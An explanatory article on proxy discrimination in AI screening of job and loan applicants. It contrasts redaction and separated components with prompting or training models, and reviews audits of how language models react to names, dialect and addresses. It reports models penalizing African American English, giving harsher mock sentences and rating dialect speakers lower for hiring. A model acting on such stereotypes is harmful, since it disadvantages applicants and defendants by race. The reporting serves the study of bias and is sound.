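# Architectural isolation and in-model debiasing as defenses against proxy discrimination

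## What is proxy discrimination, and where can a defense be placed?

Proxy discrimination means disadvantaging a protected group by relying on a detail that stands in for membership in it. A bank that never asks about race can still turn away most Black borrowers in a segregated city by refusing to lend in certain postal codes. Software that ranks job applicants can do the same with a surname, a college or a turn of phrase, whether or not anyone meant it to. The problem has grown as employers, lenders and insurers have come to use machine-learning systems for parts of their decisions, and more recently large language models, which process a whole cover letter rather than the few fields older software used.

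Deleting race and sex from the inputs does not prevent proxy discrimination. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, attribute this to redundant encodings, meaning that the remaining data still predict the removed attribute. Engineers have two broad options beyond deletion. Architectural isolation means building the system so that chosen proxies never reach the component that makes the decision. In-model debiasing means giving the model those proxies but prompting, training or editing it so that its decisions do not depend on them.

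### Protected attributes and proxies

A protected attribute is a characteristic that the law forbids using as the basis for certain decisions. For US employment, the central list comes from Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964: race, color, religion, sex and national origin. Other statutes cover disability and housing, and Swisher, in *Classifying and Countering AI Proxy Discrimination*, points out that they share one design: they name a characteristic and prohibit decisions that disadvantage people because of it. Machine-learning systems usually sort people by features such as commute distance, word choice or gaps in employment rather than by protected attributes, but any of these features may correlate with race or sex.

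A proxy is a detail of that kind. It gives information about a protected attribute but is not one itself. The California Civil Rights Council's *Final Unmodified Text of Proposed Employment Regulations Regarding Automated-Decision Systems* (2025) defines it as "a characteristic or category closely correlated with a basis protected by the Act". How close the correlation must be remains open. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, a law review article on how courts and programmers use the term, finds no consensus. It adds that zip code and income, which most people would name first, may correlate with race less strongly than online purchases or location data.

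Measuring the correlation is awkward too, because an average can hide the telling cases. Suppose a few applicants list membership in a society for Black engineers. Across the whole pool that line correlates only weakly with race, since most Black applicants do not list it, yet for the people who do, it comes close to settling the matter. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, a paper on lending models, therefore scores each feature by its most revealing value. The test starts from the Bayes factor, which is how many times more common a value is inside the group than outside it. It flags a feature when, among the people who share some value of it, the proportion belonging to the group reaches

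T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

where π is the group's share of the whole pool and B is the Bayes factor that the tester has set as the limit. With B = 19 and a group that makes up half the pool, T is 95%. For a group that makes up 3% of the pool, T is about 37%. A flat limit of 95% for everyone would leave the small group worse protected, since a detail would have to be about 614 times as common among its members as among other people before the test caught it.

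A detail that reveals a protected attribute does no harm until something relies on it. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes proxy capacity, which is how well the attribute could be reconstructed from the detail, from proxy use, which is how much the detail changes the prediction. A photograph of a face has high proxy capacity for skin color, but a given face-recognition system may or may not use it to anyone's disadvantage. Isolation lowers the proxy capacity of whatever reaches the decision component, while in-model debiasing leaves that capacity unchanged and tries to prevent proxy use.

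### Three ways a proxy enters a decision

Some proxies are deliberate. In the mid-twentieth century, after legislatures had barred banks and insurers from discriminating by race, many firms turned to redlining, refusing to serve mostly Black districts. The reason behind the choice makes such a proxy deliberate. *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (Prince and Schwarcz, 2020) shows this with a 1993 Supreme Court case about an employer that had fired a man whose pension was about to vest. The Court held that years of service are not the same as age, even though the two rise together, but added that the case would be different if the employer had targeted pension status on the assumption that workers with that status are older. The reason now matters even more in US lending, where a 2026 official comment, quoted in NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity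 Act Protections*, covers neutral criteria only if someone designed or applied them as proxies on purpose.

Other proxies enter a model because they predict the outcome. Prince and Schwarcz imagine a life insurer whose model charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans' access to genetic testing for BRCA variants, which raise the risk of certain cancers. Nobody at the insurer chose to charge them more. The model does so because membership predicts claims, since members are more likely to carry the variants. Adding the genetic information to the model would test this explanation. If membership then stopped predicting claims, it was a proxy for genetics. Adding race instead would probably not change how well membership predicts claims, so on this account the insurer discriminates by proxy on genetics and only incidentally burdens Black customers.

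Prince and Schwarcz reserve the term "proxy discrimination" for cases where a detail is useful because of its link to the protected trait. The wider usage, which counts any disadvantageous reliance on a proxy, is easier to apply from outside because an auditor can observe reliance but can seldom observe why a correlation exists. Prince and Schwarcz consider it virtually inevitable that removing the obvious proxies will lead a model to less obvious ones when a protected trait predicts the outcome and nothing else in the data measures the same thing more directly. Hiring meets this condition less clearly than health insurance does, unless the model learns from the past choices of biased managers, in which case race predicts the target by construction. A general-purpose language model fits this account only loosely, because it was not trained on the employer's outcomes and brings associations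 from the text it learned from.

The hardest proxies to handle are also relevant to the decision. Length of credit history helps a lender judge risk but also reveals age, as Sharma notes. Fluency in Tamil can indicate ethnicity, but a clinic with Tamil-speaking patients has good reason to want it. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) calls a characteristic a "resolving variable" if the protected attribute influences it in a way people accept as fair. Its example is graduate admission at Berkeley, where women had a lower overall admission rate because more of them applied to competitive departments; within departments they did slightly better than men. Whether department choice excuses the gap is a judgment about fairness that data can't settle, and so is whether it is fair to consider the college on a résumé.

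### One applicant file

An invented applicant makes these distinctions easier to follow. Keisha Booker applies to a hospital for a job as a payroll analyst.

| Item | What the file contains | What it reveals | Bearing on the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Keisha Booker | Probably race and sex | None |
| Street address | 2217 Alder Street, in a mostly Black district | Race, income | Slight: the commute |
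| Cover letter | An account of her payroll work, with sentences such as "When I run payroll, the checks be right" | Race, through a verb form typical of African American English | The content matters; the grammar matters only if the job calls for formal writing |
| College | Economics degree from Spelman College, a historically Black women's college | Race and sex | The degree matters |
| Volunteering | Treasurer of a food pantry at an African Methodist Episcopal church | Religion, race | The bookkeeping matters; the church does not |
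| Work history | Six years in payroll at two firms, with an eleven-month gap | Approximate age; the gap may suggest childbirth or illness | The strongest evidence in the file |

Only the name is purely a proxy. Every other line mixes something the hospital may want to know with something it should not consider, often in the same sentence. It is easy to delete "Spelman College" and keep "economics degree", but removing the dialect while keeping what Booker says about her work requires rewriting her letter.

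Disputes over real systems concern the same items. Swisher cites a 2025 complaint against Sirius XM, alleging that the broadcaster's screening software used schools, employment history and zip codes in ways that disproportionately excluded Black applicants. An employer can answer that a zip code predicts commuting time. Smaller details can also act as proxies. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), a study of anonymised résumés, built its Tamil female profiles from languages, school activities, volunteering and hobbies, including Indian dance, drawing kolam patterns for Deepavali events and singing at temple prayers.

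### The path from file to decision

Booker's file passes through five stages in a typical automated process, though some employers merge or skip a few.

At intake, the hospital's portal receives the documents and gives them a number. Redaction happens at this stage, when a clerk or a program removes the name, the address and whatever else the employer has listed. The law already requires a modest form of isolation here. The California Civil Rights Council requires employers to keep data on applicants' race, sex and national origin, and any form that collects it must be separate or detachable from the application. This keeps the attributes themselves away from the decision but leaves their proxies in the file.

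Next, a program extracts fields such as degree, years in payroll and software skills from the file. At the summary stage, a language model may also write a paragraph about the applicant for the next component to read. The second isolation method, separated components, divides the work here, so that one component reads everything and the decision component receives only the fields or the summary. How much this protects against proxy discrimination depends on what information the decision component receives. "Six years of payroll experience" reveals little about race, but "a Spelman graduate active in her church" reveals nearly as much as the name did.

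The two approaches meet most directly at the scoring step. If a language model does the scoring, all three in-model methods can be applied to it. Prompting adds an instruction to disregard race and anything that suggests it. Training adjusts the model's parameters, for instance with pairs of files that differ only in the name and should receive the same score. Activation editing alters the numbers the model computes internally as it reads, to remove information about race. An employer could use the same methods on the models that extract and summarize. A fixed scoring rule, the third isolation method, replaces the model's judgment with a published formula, such as two points for each year in payroll and five for a relevant degree. The formula doesn't use Booker's name, so the name cannot directly affect her score, but it could still affect the model that counted her years.

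Finally, a recruiter reviews the ranking. If the recruiter opens the original file, the isolation ends there. California's definition of an automated-decision system includes any computational process that "facilitates human decision making", and a summarizer that a recruiter relies on fits that description about as well as a scorer does.

Some designs fall between isolation and in-model debiasing. Sharma's feature adjuster corrects a feature that reveals too much about group membership, such as length of credit history, using the applicant's other features, so that no corrected value points strongly to one group. The lending model receives only the corrected value, as it would under isolation, but that value retains part of the proxy's useful signal.

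Letting the decision component see a proxy can also be justified. Kilbertus and colleagues show why with a linear score, λ_P·P + λ_X·X, where P is the proxy and X is another feature that the proxy partly causes, at a rate β. Changing P by one unit then changes the score by λ_P + λ_X·β. Suppose P marks Booker's district, where employers are so scarce that living there reduces a person's experience by one year (β = −1), and the scorer awards three points per year (λ_X = 3). Hiding the address sets λ_P to zero, but residents still lose three points. A scorer that receives the address can set λ_P to 3 and cancel the loss, but two applicants with identical experience then get different scores because of where they live. On Kilbertus and colleagues' analysis, hiding the proxy is enough when it influences no other feature in the file. Even a name can fail that condition, since Booker would have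 a shorter work history if earlier employers had passed over her because of her name.

### Equal treatment of a file, equal rates between groups

The cancelling scorer achieves one kind of equality but removes another, and discrimination law has a term for violating each. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact means burdening a protected group more through a neutral-looking practice that lacks sufficient justification. European law draws a similar line between direct and indirect discrimination. The boundary can be hard to place. *Conscientious Classification* (d'Alessandro, O'Neil and LaGatta, 2019) gives redlining as a classic example of disparate impact, while Prince and Schwarcz class it as disparate treatment because of the motive behind it.

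Each idea has a rough statistical counterpart. Counterfactual invariance means that a decision stays the same when only the protected attribute or its proxy changes. d'Alessandro and colleagues test for it by running the same files through the system with the attribute set one way and then the other, and averaging the difference in output. They consider this almost trivial when the tester controls all of the system's inputs. Equal selection rates, which computer scientists call demographic parity, is a property of the whole pool and holds when the system advances the same share of each group.

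A small example shows how much the two can differ. The hospital receives 200 applications, 100 from group A and 100 from group B, and the names reveal the group. In group A, 60 people have at least three years of payroll experience, 20 have two years and 20 have less. In group B, the figures are 40, 20 and 40. Separately, 60 people in group A and 40 in group B live in postal codes near the hospital. The callback gap is the difference between the groups in the share of applicants advanced, and the flip rate is the share of files whose decision changes when only the name is changed.

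| Screening rule | Group A advanced | Group B advanced | Callback gap | Flip rate for names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three years' experience for everyone | 60% | 40% | 20 points | 0% |
| Three years for A names, two for B names | 60% | 60% | 0 points | 20% |
| A nearby postal code for everyone | 60% | 40% | 20 points | 0% |

The experience rule gives the same result whatever an applicant's name, but it advances group B at two thirds the rate of group A. That falls short of the four-fifths rule, a benchmark in US employment guidelines under which a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's counts as evidence of disparate impact. The hospital could still defend the experience rule as necessary for the job. Lowering the experience threshold for applicants with B names closes the gap, but then the 40 applicants with exactly two years of experience pass or fail by name alone. The disadvantaged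 group is also not always the one we would expect from past discrimination. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) found that language models favored female and Black candidates and penalized disabled ones.

Equal rates alone are a weak guarantee. Hardt and colleagues observe that a firm could satisfy them by choosing qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other in equal proportions. They also note that where the true outcome differs between groups, even a perfect predictor would violate equal rates. *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (Tolan, 2018) describes a conditional version that compares only people with the same legitimate characteristics. The experience rule passes this version if experience is judged legitimate, and the postal-code rule passes only if address is too.

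Swapping names cannot distinguish those two rules, since both produce a flip rate of zero and a gap of 20 points. The tester would have to suspect the address and change Booker's address as well.

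## How strongly do AI models react to names, addresses and dialect?

Testers have mostly varied names, a method borrowed from experiments on human employers. A name is easy to swap and has no bearing on the job, so a decision that changes with it is hard to justify. Recent models react only weakly to names, and often in favor of the groups that human employers have passed over. They react more strongly to dialect in most tests, and hardly anyone has tested addresses.

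### Field experiments on employers

For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent fictitious résumés in response to help-wanted ads in Boston and Chicago newspapers. They randomly gave each résumé a distinctively White or African American name, so any systematic difference in the replies had to come from the name. Résumés with White names received 50% more callbacks. According to NBER's summary, *Employers' Replies to Racial Names*, a White applicant had to send about 10 résumés to get one callback, and a Black applicant about 15. Better qualifications also raised the callback rate more for White names than for African American names.

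Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, repeated the experiment on a much larger scale, with more than 83,000 applications to jobs at 108 of the largest US employers. A distinctively Black name lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points on average, but the gap varied widely between companies, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. The average gender gap was statistically insignificant, but its standard deviation between companies was 2.7 points. Some companies favored men and others favored women, and these differences largely cancelled out in the average.

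Field experiments on hiring put different names on different résumés and compare average callback rates, because a recruiter would notice the same résumé arriving under two names. A language model that starts each request afresh retains nothing from the previous one, so a tester can submit the same résumé twice, changing only the name, and compare the decisions. This method, called a paired audit, measures the callback gap between groups and also the flip rate, which is how often changing the name changes the decision. A field experiment can't measure the flip rate because no employer judges the same résumé under both names.

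### Fourteen models, 24,024 pairs each

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran such an audit on fourteen language models from eight developers, dating from May 2023 to April 2026. For each of 6,006 entry-level US job postings, they wrote four pairs of candidate profiles, or 24,024 pairs in total. The two profiles in a pair had the same education, employment history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively White name and the other a distinctively Black one. The prompt told the model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to a phone screen. The researchers set the temperature, which controls randomness in a model's output, to zero.

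The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo, shows how the arithmetic works. In 953 pairs it advanced the White-named profile and rejected the Black-named one, and in 443 pairs it did the opposite. The other 22,628 pairs received the same answer twice. They add equally to both groups' callback rates and disappear when we subtract one rate from the other:

callback gap = (953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

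flip rate = (953 + 443) / 24,024 = 5.8%

McNemar's test then asks whether chance could produce so uneven a split. If the race suggested by the name made no difference, each flipped pair would be as likely to favor one group as the other, and we would expect about 698 on each side. With b and c as the two counts, the test statistic is

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = 509² / 1,396 ≈ 185.6

Subtracting 1 makes a small correction for counts being whole numbers. If only chance were at work, the statistic would exceed 3.84 in one audit in twenty and 10.83 in one in a thousand, so a value of 185.6 practically rules out chance. The formula assumes that the pairs are independent, but the four pairs written for the same posting are not. Gao and colleagues therefore also resampled whole postings 2,000 times and obtained a 95% confidence interval of 1.82 to 2.43 points.

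None of the thirteen later models significantly favored White names. In the table, a positive race gap means the model favored White names, and a positive gender gap means it favored male names. An asterisk marks a gap whose confidence interval includes zero. The flip rates are calculated from the published counts of discordant pairs.

| Model | Callback rate, race test | Race gap (points) | Flip rate, race | Gender gap (points) |
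|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | +2.12 | 5.8% | +1.92 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | −0.14* | 7.4% | +0.11* |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52% | −0.16* | 3.7% | −0.53 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | −0.16* | 11.7% | −0.68 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | −0.35* | 9.5% | −5.80 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 40% | −0.37 | 8.1% | −0.03* |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 58% | −0.40 | 6.9% | not reported |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | −0.61 | 3.8% | −1.85 |
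| Gemma-4-31B | 53% | −0.67 | 2.3% | −0.18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | −0.70 | 4.1% | −0.41 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44% | −1.04 | 9.2% | −2.12 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 49% | −1.04 | 5.6% | −0.63 |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | −1.60 | 5.9% | −0.67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | −3.01 | 15.2% | −0.84 |

Nine of the thirteen later models favored Black names by a statistically significant margin. Two of those results, for Gemini-2.5-flash and Grok-4.1-fast, lose significance after a correction for testing fourteen models. For gender, Gao and colleagues compared 48,048 male-female pairs per model. Only GPT-3.5-turbo favored men, while ten of the other twelve favored women and two showed no gap. Gemma-4-31B's small gender gap also loses significance after the correction.

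The relative size of these gaps depends on the base rate. Gao and colleagues put Bertrand and Mullainathan's gap at about 3.2 points on a callback rate of 6.5%, so White names received about 50% more callbacks. GPT-3.5-turbo advanced 91% of all profiles, so its gap of 2.12 points is the difference between roughly 92% and 90%, which would easily pass the four-fifths rule. The gap looks bigger in rejections, because the model rejected Black-named profiles about a quarter more often than White-named ones. Gao and colleagues also describe the model's gap as larger than the one Kline and colleagues found among employers, which they quote as 1.6 points. Kline and colleagues' own abstract gives 2.1 points, which would make the two gaps about equal.

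A model can react to names even when its callback gap is near zero. GPT-oss-120b favored the White name in 1,382 pairs and the Black name in 1,421, which almost cancel, but its decision changed in about one pair in nine. Because the model advanced only 13% of profiles, more than two in five of the White-named profiles it accepted were rejected under the Black name. Some of these flips may be noise, since a model can give different answers to the same prompt even at a temperature of zero. Submitting each file twice under the same name would measure that noise, but Gao and colleagues report no such control. They also do not explain why the same model's callback rate rose from 13% in the race test to 45% in the gender test under what they describe as a constant prompt.

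### Why audits of names disagree

Gao and colleagues interpret their results as a reversal between model generations. They suggest that models first reproduced the pro-White pattern in their training text, and that later alignment training, in which developers steer a model toward preferred responses, pushed them the other way. This is plausible, but GPT-3.5-turbo is the only evidence for the earlier pro-White stage. Gao and colleagues also find that race and gender gaps rise together across models, which would suggest a common cause, but the correlation drops from about 0.31 to −0.07 when GPT-3.5-turbo is excluded.

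An earlier audit, *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* by Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, started from 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district, each with a résumé and a transcript of recorded interview answers. It first compared how often a model rated real applicants of different races above several cutoffs. Black and Hispanic applicants did better than White applicants at the highest cutoff and worse at the next, and all groups were nearly equal at the lowest. The estimates were imprecise, and even precise ones could not have separated bias from real differences in qualifications.

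They therefore created eight matched versions of each applicant's file, one for every combination of four racial groups and two genders, by changing the name, title and pronouns. They also replaced the applicant's college with one of three large Texas universities, chosen without regard to race or gender. Eight models rated each version from 1 to 5. The models gave female versions moderately higher ratings than male ones, and generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian versions moderately above White ones. GPT-3.5, one of the eight, showed disparities of about average size. Gao and colleagues, by contrast, found that GPT-3.5-turbo favored White and male names. The two audits used different files, jobs, wording and answer formats, and possibly different versions of the model.

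Auditors may be able to detect more bias from a score than from a yes-or-no decision. A decision changes only when the file is close to the model's threshold. If Booker's six years in payroll put her far above it, her name could lower the model's estimate of her without changing the decision, though a score might show the difference. If an audit's files are all clearly strong or clearly weak, few decisions will therefore change, even if the model is biased.

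Earlier work on charitable aid found that models favored minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalized some of them when ranking them side by side. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage with five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The study put 40 pairs of first and last names on 12 base profiles in each field and asked for a rating, a yes-or-no decision or a ranking of four candidates. None of the 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. In the yes-or-no hiring test, Black and White callback rates differed by 0.2 points, with an interval that includes zero.

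That test could reliably detect a gap of about half a point, which is smaller than most of the significant gaps in Gao and colleagues' audit. Its result does not contradict those gaps outright, because the two audits share only one model, Qwen3.5-397B, and twelve profiles may include few borderline cases. The ratings were also slightly higher for Black names, by 0.047 points on the five-point scale, the same direction Gaebler and colleagues reported.

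Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties when they asked models to rank applications, because a model forced to order identical files must pick arbitrarily, often by position. When they showed the models four copies of one application under names from four racial groups, every model gave all four the same rank. Asked afterwards in an open question what the request was for, the models described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. But they also tied candidates who differed only in a hobby or a neighborhood, and called those requests fairness tests just as often. A tie between obvious copies therefore doesn't show how a model treats race. The researchers got usable rankings only by mixing applications of different quality. In those rankings, being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places, an effect at least comparable to the largest demographic one.

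An audit can create a gap by accident. In one of Vohra and Ravikiran's side tests, which used reworded instructions, Black-named applications appeared to score 0.32 points lower. The schedule had matched names to applications unevenly, so the Black names were on weaker applications. When Vohra and Ravikiran compared the same applications under both kinds of name, the difference shrank to 0.01.

Other name audits differ in just as many ways at once. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) summarizes several of them. One found that, across 42 prompt templates, models gave worse advice about people with names associated with racial minorities and women. Another, with 750,000 prompts, found that hiring and salary recommendations favored White women's names. Because the results disagree, it is unsafe to apply one audit's result to another employer's system,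 even when both use the same model. In the better-controlled tests of recent models, however, names have consistently had small average effects on hiring, usually changing callback rates by one or two percentage points at most.

### Dialect

Dialect is harder to swap than a name because it runs through whole sentences. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) adapted the matched guise method from sociolinguistics, in which listeners judge recordings of speakers in two dialects. The study used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into standard American English. Hofmann and colleagues inserted each version into a prompt such as "a person who says … tends to be" and measured the probability that the model gave to possible next words, such as "intelligent" or "lazy". The prompt never mentioned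 race. Because each pair had the same meaning, a difference in the probabilities had to come from the dialect. A second version with unmatched tweets, which is less controlled but closer to real life, gave consistent results overall.

The twelve models, of which GPT-4 was the newest, associated African American English with worse traits and less prestigious jobs. They linked it most strongly to jobs such as cook, soldier and guard, and least to jobs such as psychologist, professor and economist. In mock trials where the only evidence was a sentence the defendant had uttered, the models convicted 68.7% of speakers of African American English and 62.1% of speakers of standard English. For first-degree murder, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of speakers of African American English and 22.8% of speakers of standard English. A single grammatical feature, such as the habitual "be" in Booker's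 "the checks be right", was enough to trigger the stereotypes. Yet when the prompt named African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced only positive adjectives. Training on human feedback had improved the models' statements about race without removing their reaction to dialect.

These models are now old, but later tests show the same pattern. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) compares the effects of names and dialect in 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The models answered yes-or-no questions about short texts, including whether the person was hireable. Replacing a White name with a Black one raised the share of "yes" answers on hireability by an average of 3.1 percentage points, while replacing standard English with African American English lowered it by an average of 30.5 points. All 19 models showed both the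 increase for Black names and the decrease for African American English. Törnberg suggests that developers have corrected the bias against Black names, which auditors can see most easily, but not the less visible bias against dialect. The results are consistent with this explanation but do not test it.

The 30-point drop probably overstates what would happen to Booker's application. It comes from 15 pairs of short self-introductions into which Törnberg systematically inserted features of the dialect, and Hofmann and colleagues had found that a higher density of these features strengthens the stereotypes. The models also had little other information to judge, whereas Booker's file includes six years of payroll work. A job that requires formal writing could justify part of the penalty, but not the lower ratings for intelligence and self-discipline that most of the models also gave.

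Models can react more strongly when they compare candidates directly. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) asked three models to rate the same 2,019 tweet pairs on twelve traits. They reported the gaps as Cohen's d, the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences, where 0.5 counts as a medium effect. When the models rated each tweet separately, standard English scored 0.59 to 0.69 higher on articulation. Showing both versions together widened most of the gaps, and DeepSeek-V3's average effect grew by about 52%. Vohra and Ravikiran found no comparable change for names. A recruiter who asks a model to rank cover letters may therefore get more dialect bias than one who asks it to score each letter separately.

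The effect also appears in German. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) paired 350 Wikipedia passages in seven German dialects with standard German versions and presented each pair to ten models as the work of two writers. In one task, the models suggested which writer should apply for a job such as psychiatrist and which for one such as farmworker. All ten models reproduced the stereotypes in their decisions, and Llama-3.1 70B consistently suggested the job that required less education for the dialect writer. Telling the models that a writer used a dialect increased the bias further. Kondapally and colleagues saw a similar increase when they labeled the dialects in side-by-side comparisons. Hofmann and colleagues had found the reverse when race was mentioned openly, so training that reduces bias in response to the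 words "African American" may not extend to the name of a dialect.

For housing the measured effects are much smaller. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, tested ten open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can inspect, on 260 sentences in four varieties of English. They calculated

q = log P(word | dialect) − log P(word | standard English)

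with an adjustment for word length, so that zero means no difference and a q of 0.18 means that the dialect makes a word about 20% more likely. In a tenant-screening prompt, African American English raised negative words by an average of only 0.03 but lowered positive ones by 0.22, which makes words such as "trustworthy" and "reliable" about 20% less likely. As a check, Abdullah and Orji replaced the dialect with a trivial difference, such as a person who likes red and a person who likes blue. This alone shifted the probabilities almost as much, and the dialect effects exceeded it only modestly. Abdullah and Orji accordingly rely on which words shifted and on how consistent the shift was across models. They also measured word probabilities and not decisions, so the figures cannot tell us how many tenants a landlord's software would reject.

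### Addresses

Redlining made the address the textbook proxy, but few if any audits of language models vary the address alone. None of the large audits above does so. Gao and colleagues varied names within a posting, so the posting's location was the same for both candidates, and Gaebler and colleagues removed addresses from the applications by hand. Vohra and Ravikiran varied the neighborhood in some rankings, but only as a neutral detail, with neighborhoods matched so that the choice should not matter. The resulting ties came from nearly identical files placed side by side, so they don't show how a model would treat a mostly Black district.

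Evidence about people gives reason to expect that addresses affect language models. Abdullah and Orji describe a study of home insurance in which agents asked Black callers about the location of their neighborhood significantly earlier than they asked White callers. This is consistent with agents recognizing race by voice and then using the address to decide how to proceed. It is not known whether language models use an address on a form in a similar way. The small effects of names do not settle the question, because training that corrects for a name like "Lakisha" may not correct for a postal code, just as it has not corrected for dialect.

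An address audit is also harder to design, because moving Booker from Alder Street to a mostly White suburb changes her commute and suggests a different income. A fair comparison would need pairs of addresses with the same travel time to the hospital, in districts with similar incomes but different racial makeup. It would need many such pairs, so that the result doesn't depend on a single street. The problem is worse in lending, because a house's location affects its value as collateral. Before choosing what to hold constant, the tester would have to decide which differences between districts a lender may take into account.

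### What a paired audit cannot show

A paired audit misses any proxy it does not vary, as the hospital's postal-code rule showed. A tester who asked Törnberg's 19 models only about names and hireability would have concluded that they treat Black applicants slightly better than White ones. The tester would have missed the penalty for dialect and the lower self-discipline ratings that 18 of the models gave people with Black names. Gaebler and colleagues add that a system that deletes names before scoring would pass any name audit but could still penalize applicants for the remaining details.

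Names are also an imprecise signal of race. They suggest social class and foreignness too, and Vohra and Ravikiran note that their design cannot separate these from race. A model may also fail to connect a name with any group. Gaebler and colleagues checked for this second problem by asking their models to state each synthetic applicant's race and gender. In most cases, the answers matched the intended group more than 90% of the time. Without such a check, finding no difference between groups could mean either that the model treats them equally or that it did not connect the names with the groups.

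The result also holds only for the instructions and settings tested. The pattern persisted when Gaebler and colleagues reworded their prompt in four ways, removed the interview transcripts and moved the job to a mostly White district in West Virginia, but they tried these variations only on GPT-3.5. Other changes matter more, such as adding realistic details about an employer, which can bring out a bias that a bare prompt does not. Step-by-step reasoning may matter too. Gao and colleagues switched it off in the GPT-5 family, but an employer might leave it on. When Vohra and Ravikiran enabled it for two models, a small advantage for Black names in the hiring ratings fell from 0.075 points to 0.009, but they treat this as exploratory because they tested only those two models in one field.

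## Does telling a model to ignore a name work as well as hiding it?

If an audit finds that Keisha Booker's name changes her score, the easiest remedy is to add a sentence to the prompt telling the model to disregard race and sex. Such instructions often shrink the average gap between groups, but they do not reliably produce the decision the model would make if it never saw that information. In the most direct comparison so far, they moved the model's answers further from that decision. That comparison used stated race and gender rather than names, so it is only indirect evidence about names.

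### Early success with instructions

The early evidence for prompting comes from *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023). They tested Claude 2.0, now several generations old, on 70 short scenarios that call for a yes-or-no decision about a person, such as whether to approve a loan or make a job offer. A language model wrote the scenarios, and "yes" was meant to be the favorable answer in each. Filling in each scenario with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five races produced 9,450 prompts.

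For each prompt, they recorded how strongly the model leaned toward "yes", measured in log-odds:

log-odds = ln(P(yes) / P(no))

Log-odds of 0 mean a 50% probability of "yes", +1 means 73% and +3 means 95%. Percentages are a poor measure here because many answers are close to 0% or 100%, where even a large change in log-odds barely changes the percentage. The discrimination score is the difference in log-odds between a group and the reference person, a white man aged 60. With no instruction, Claude 2.0 favored women, non-binary people and people of color over the reference person and disfavored people older than 60. The race and gender effects were much smaller when names replaced the explicit labels.

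Tamkin and colleagues then added an instruction telling the model that discrimination is illegal. In another, they said that a technical quirk had forced the user to include the full profile, and asked the model to decide as if it had seen a redacted version. Either instruction cut the average discrimination score to about 0.15, which is still enough to move a 50% chance to about 54%. The new decisions correlated at about 92% with the original ones, so the instructions had not simply made the model give everyone the same answer.

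That check compared the new decisions with the model's original, biased decisions, not with its decisions on redacted profiles. A correlation also doesn't detect a shift that all the answers share. If an instruction added three points to every log-odds value, the correlation would be perfect even though many refusals had become approvals.

The prompts had flaws too. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) checked the sets of prompts that were meant to differ only in race and found other differences in 91% of them. One set described a 60-year-old military recruit as "elderly" when she was white and "young" when she was Hispanic. In two scenarios, "yes" was the unfavorable answer.

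### Instructions compared with real blinding

Christian and Mazor kept 65 of the scenarios and rebuilt them from fixed templates, so that only race, gender and the matching grammar changed. Two genders and four races gave 520 prompts. Another 65 prompts left out race and gender and called the person "they". The model's answer to one of these is the blinded baseline, the decision the same model gives without that information in its input. A tester can obtain this baseline from a model for every file, but can only guess at it for a human recruiter.

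The researchers tested GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, with three short instructions. The first told the model not to discriminate based on race or gender, the second told it to ignore both, and the third asked what it would have decided without knowing either. The researchers then averaged the absolute difference in log-odds from the blinded baseline across the 520 prompts.

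| What the model received | Qwen2.5-7B: distance from baseline | GPT-4.1: distance from baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Race and gender, no instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Told not to discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Told to ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Asked what it would have decided without knowing | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Shown a redacted copy in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

With every intervention in the table, the answers were further from the blinded ones than they were with no instruction. They were furthest when the question asked most directly for the blinded decision.

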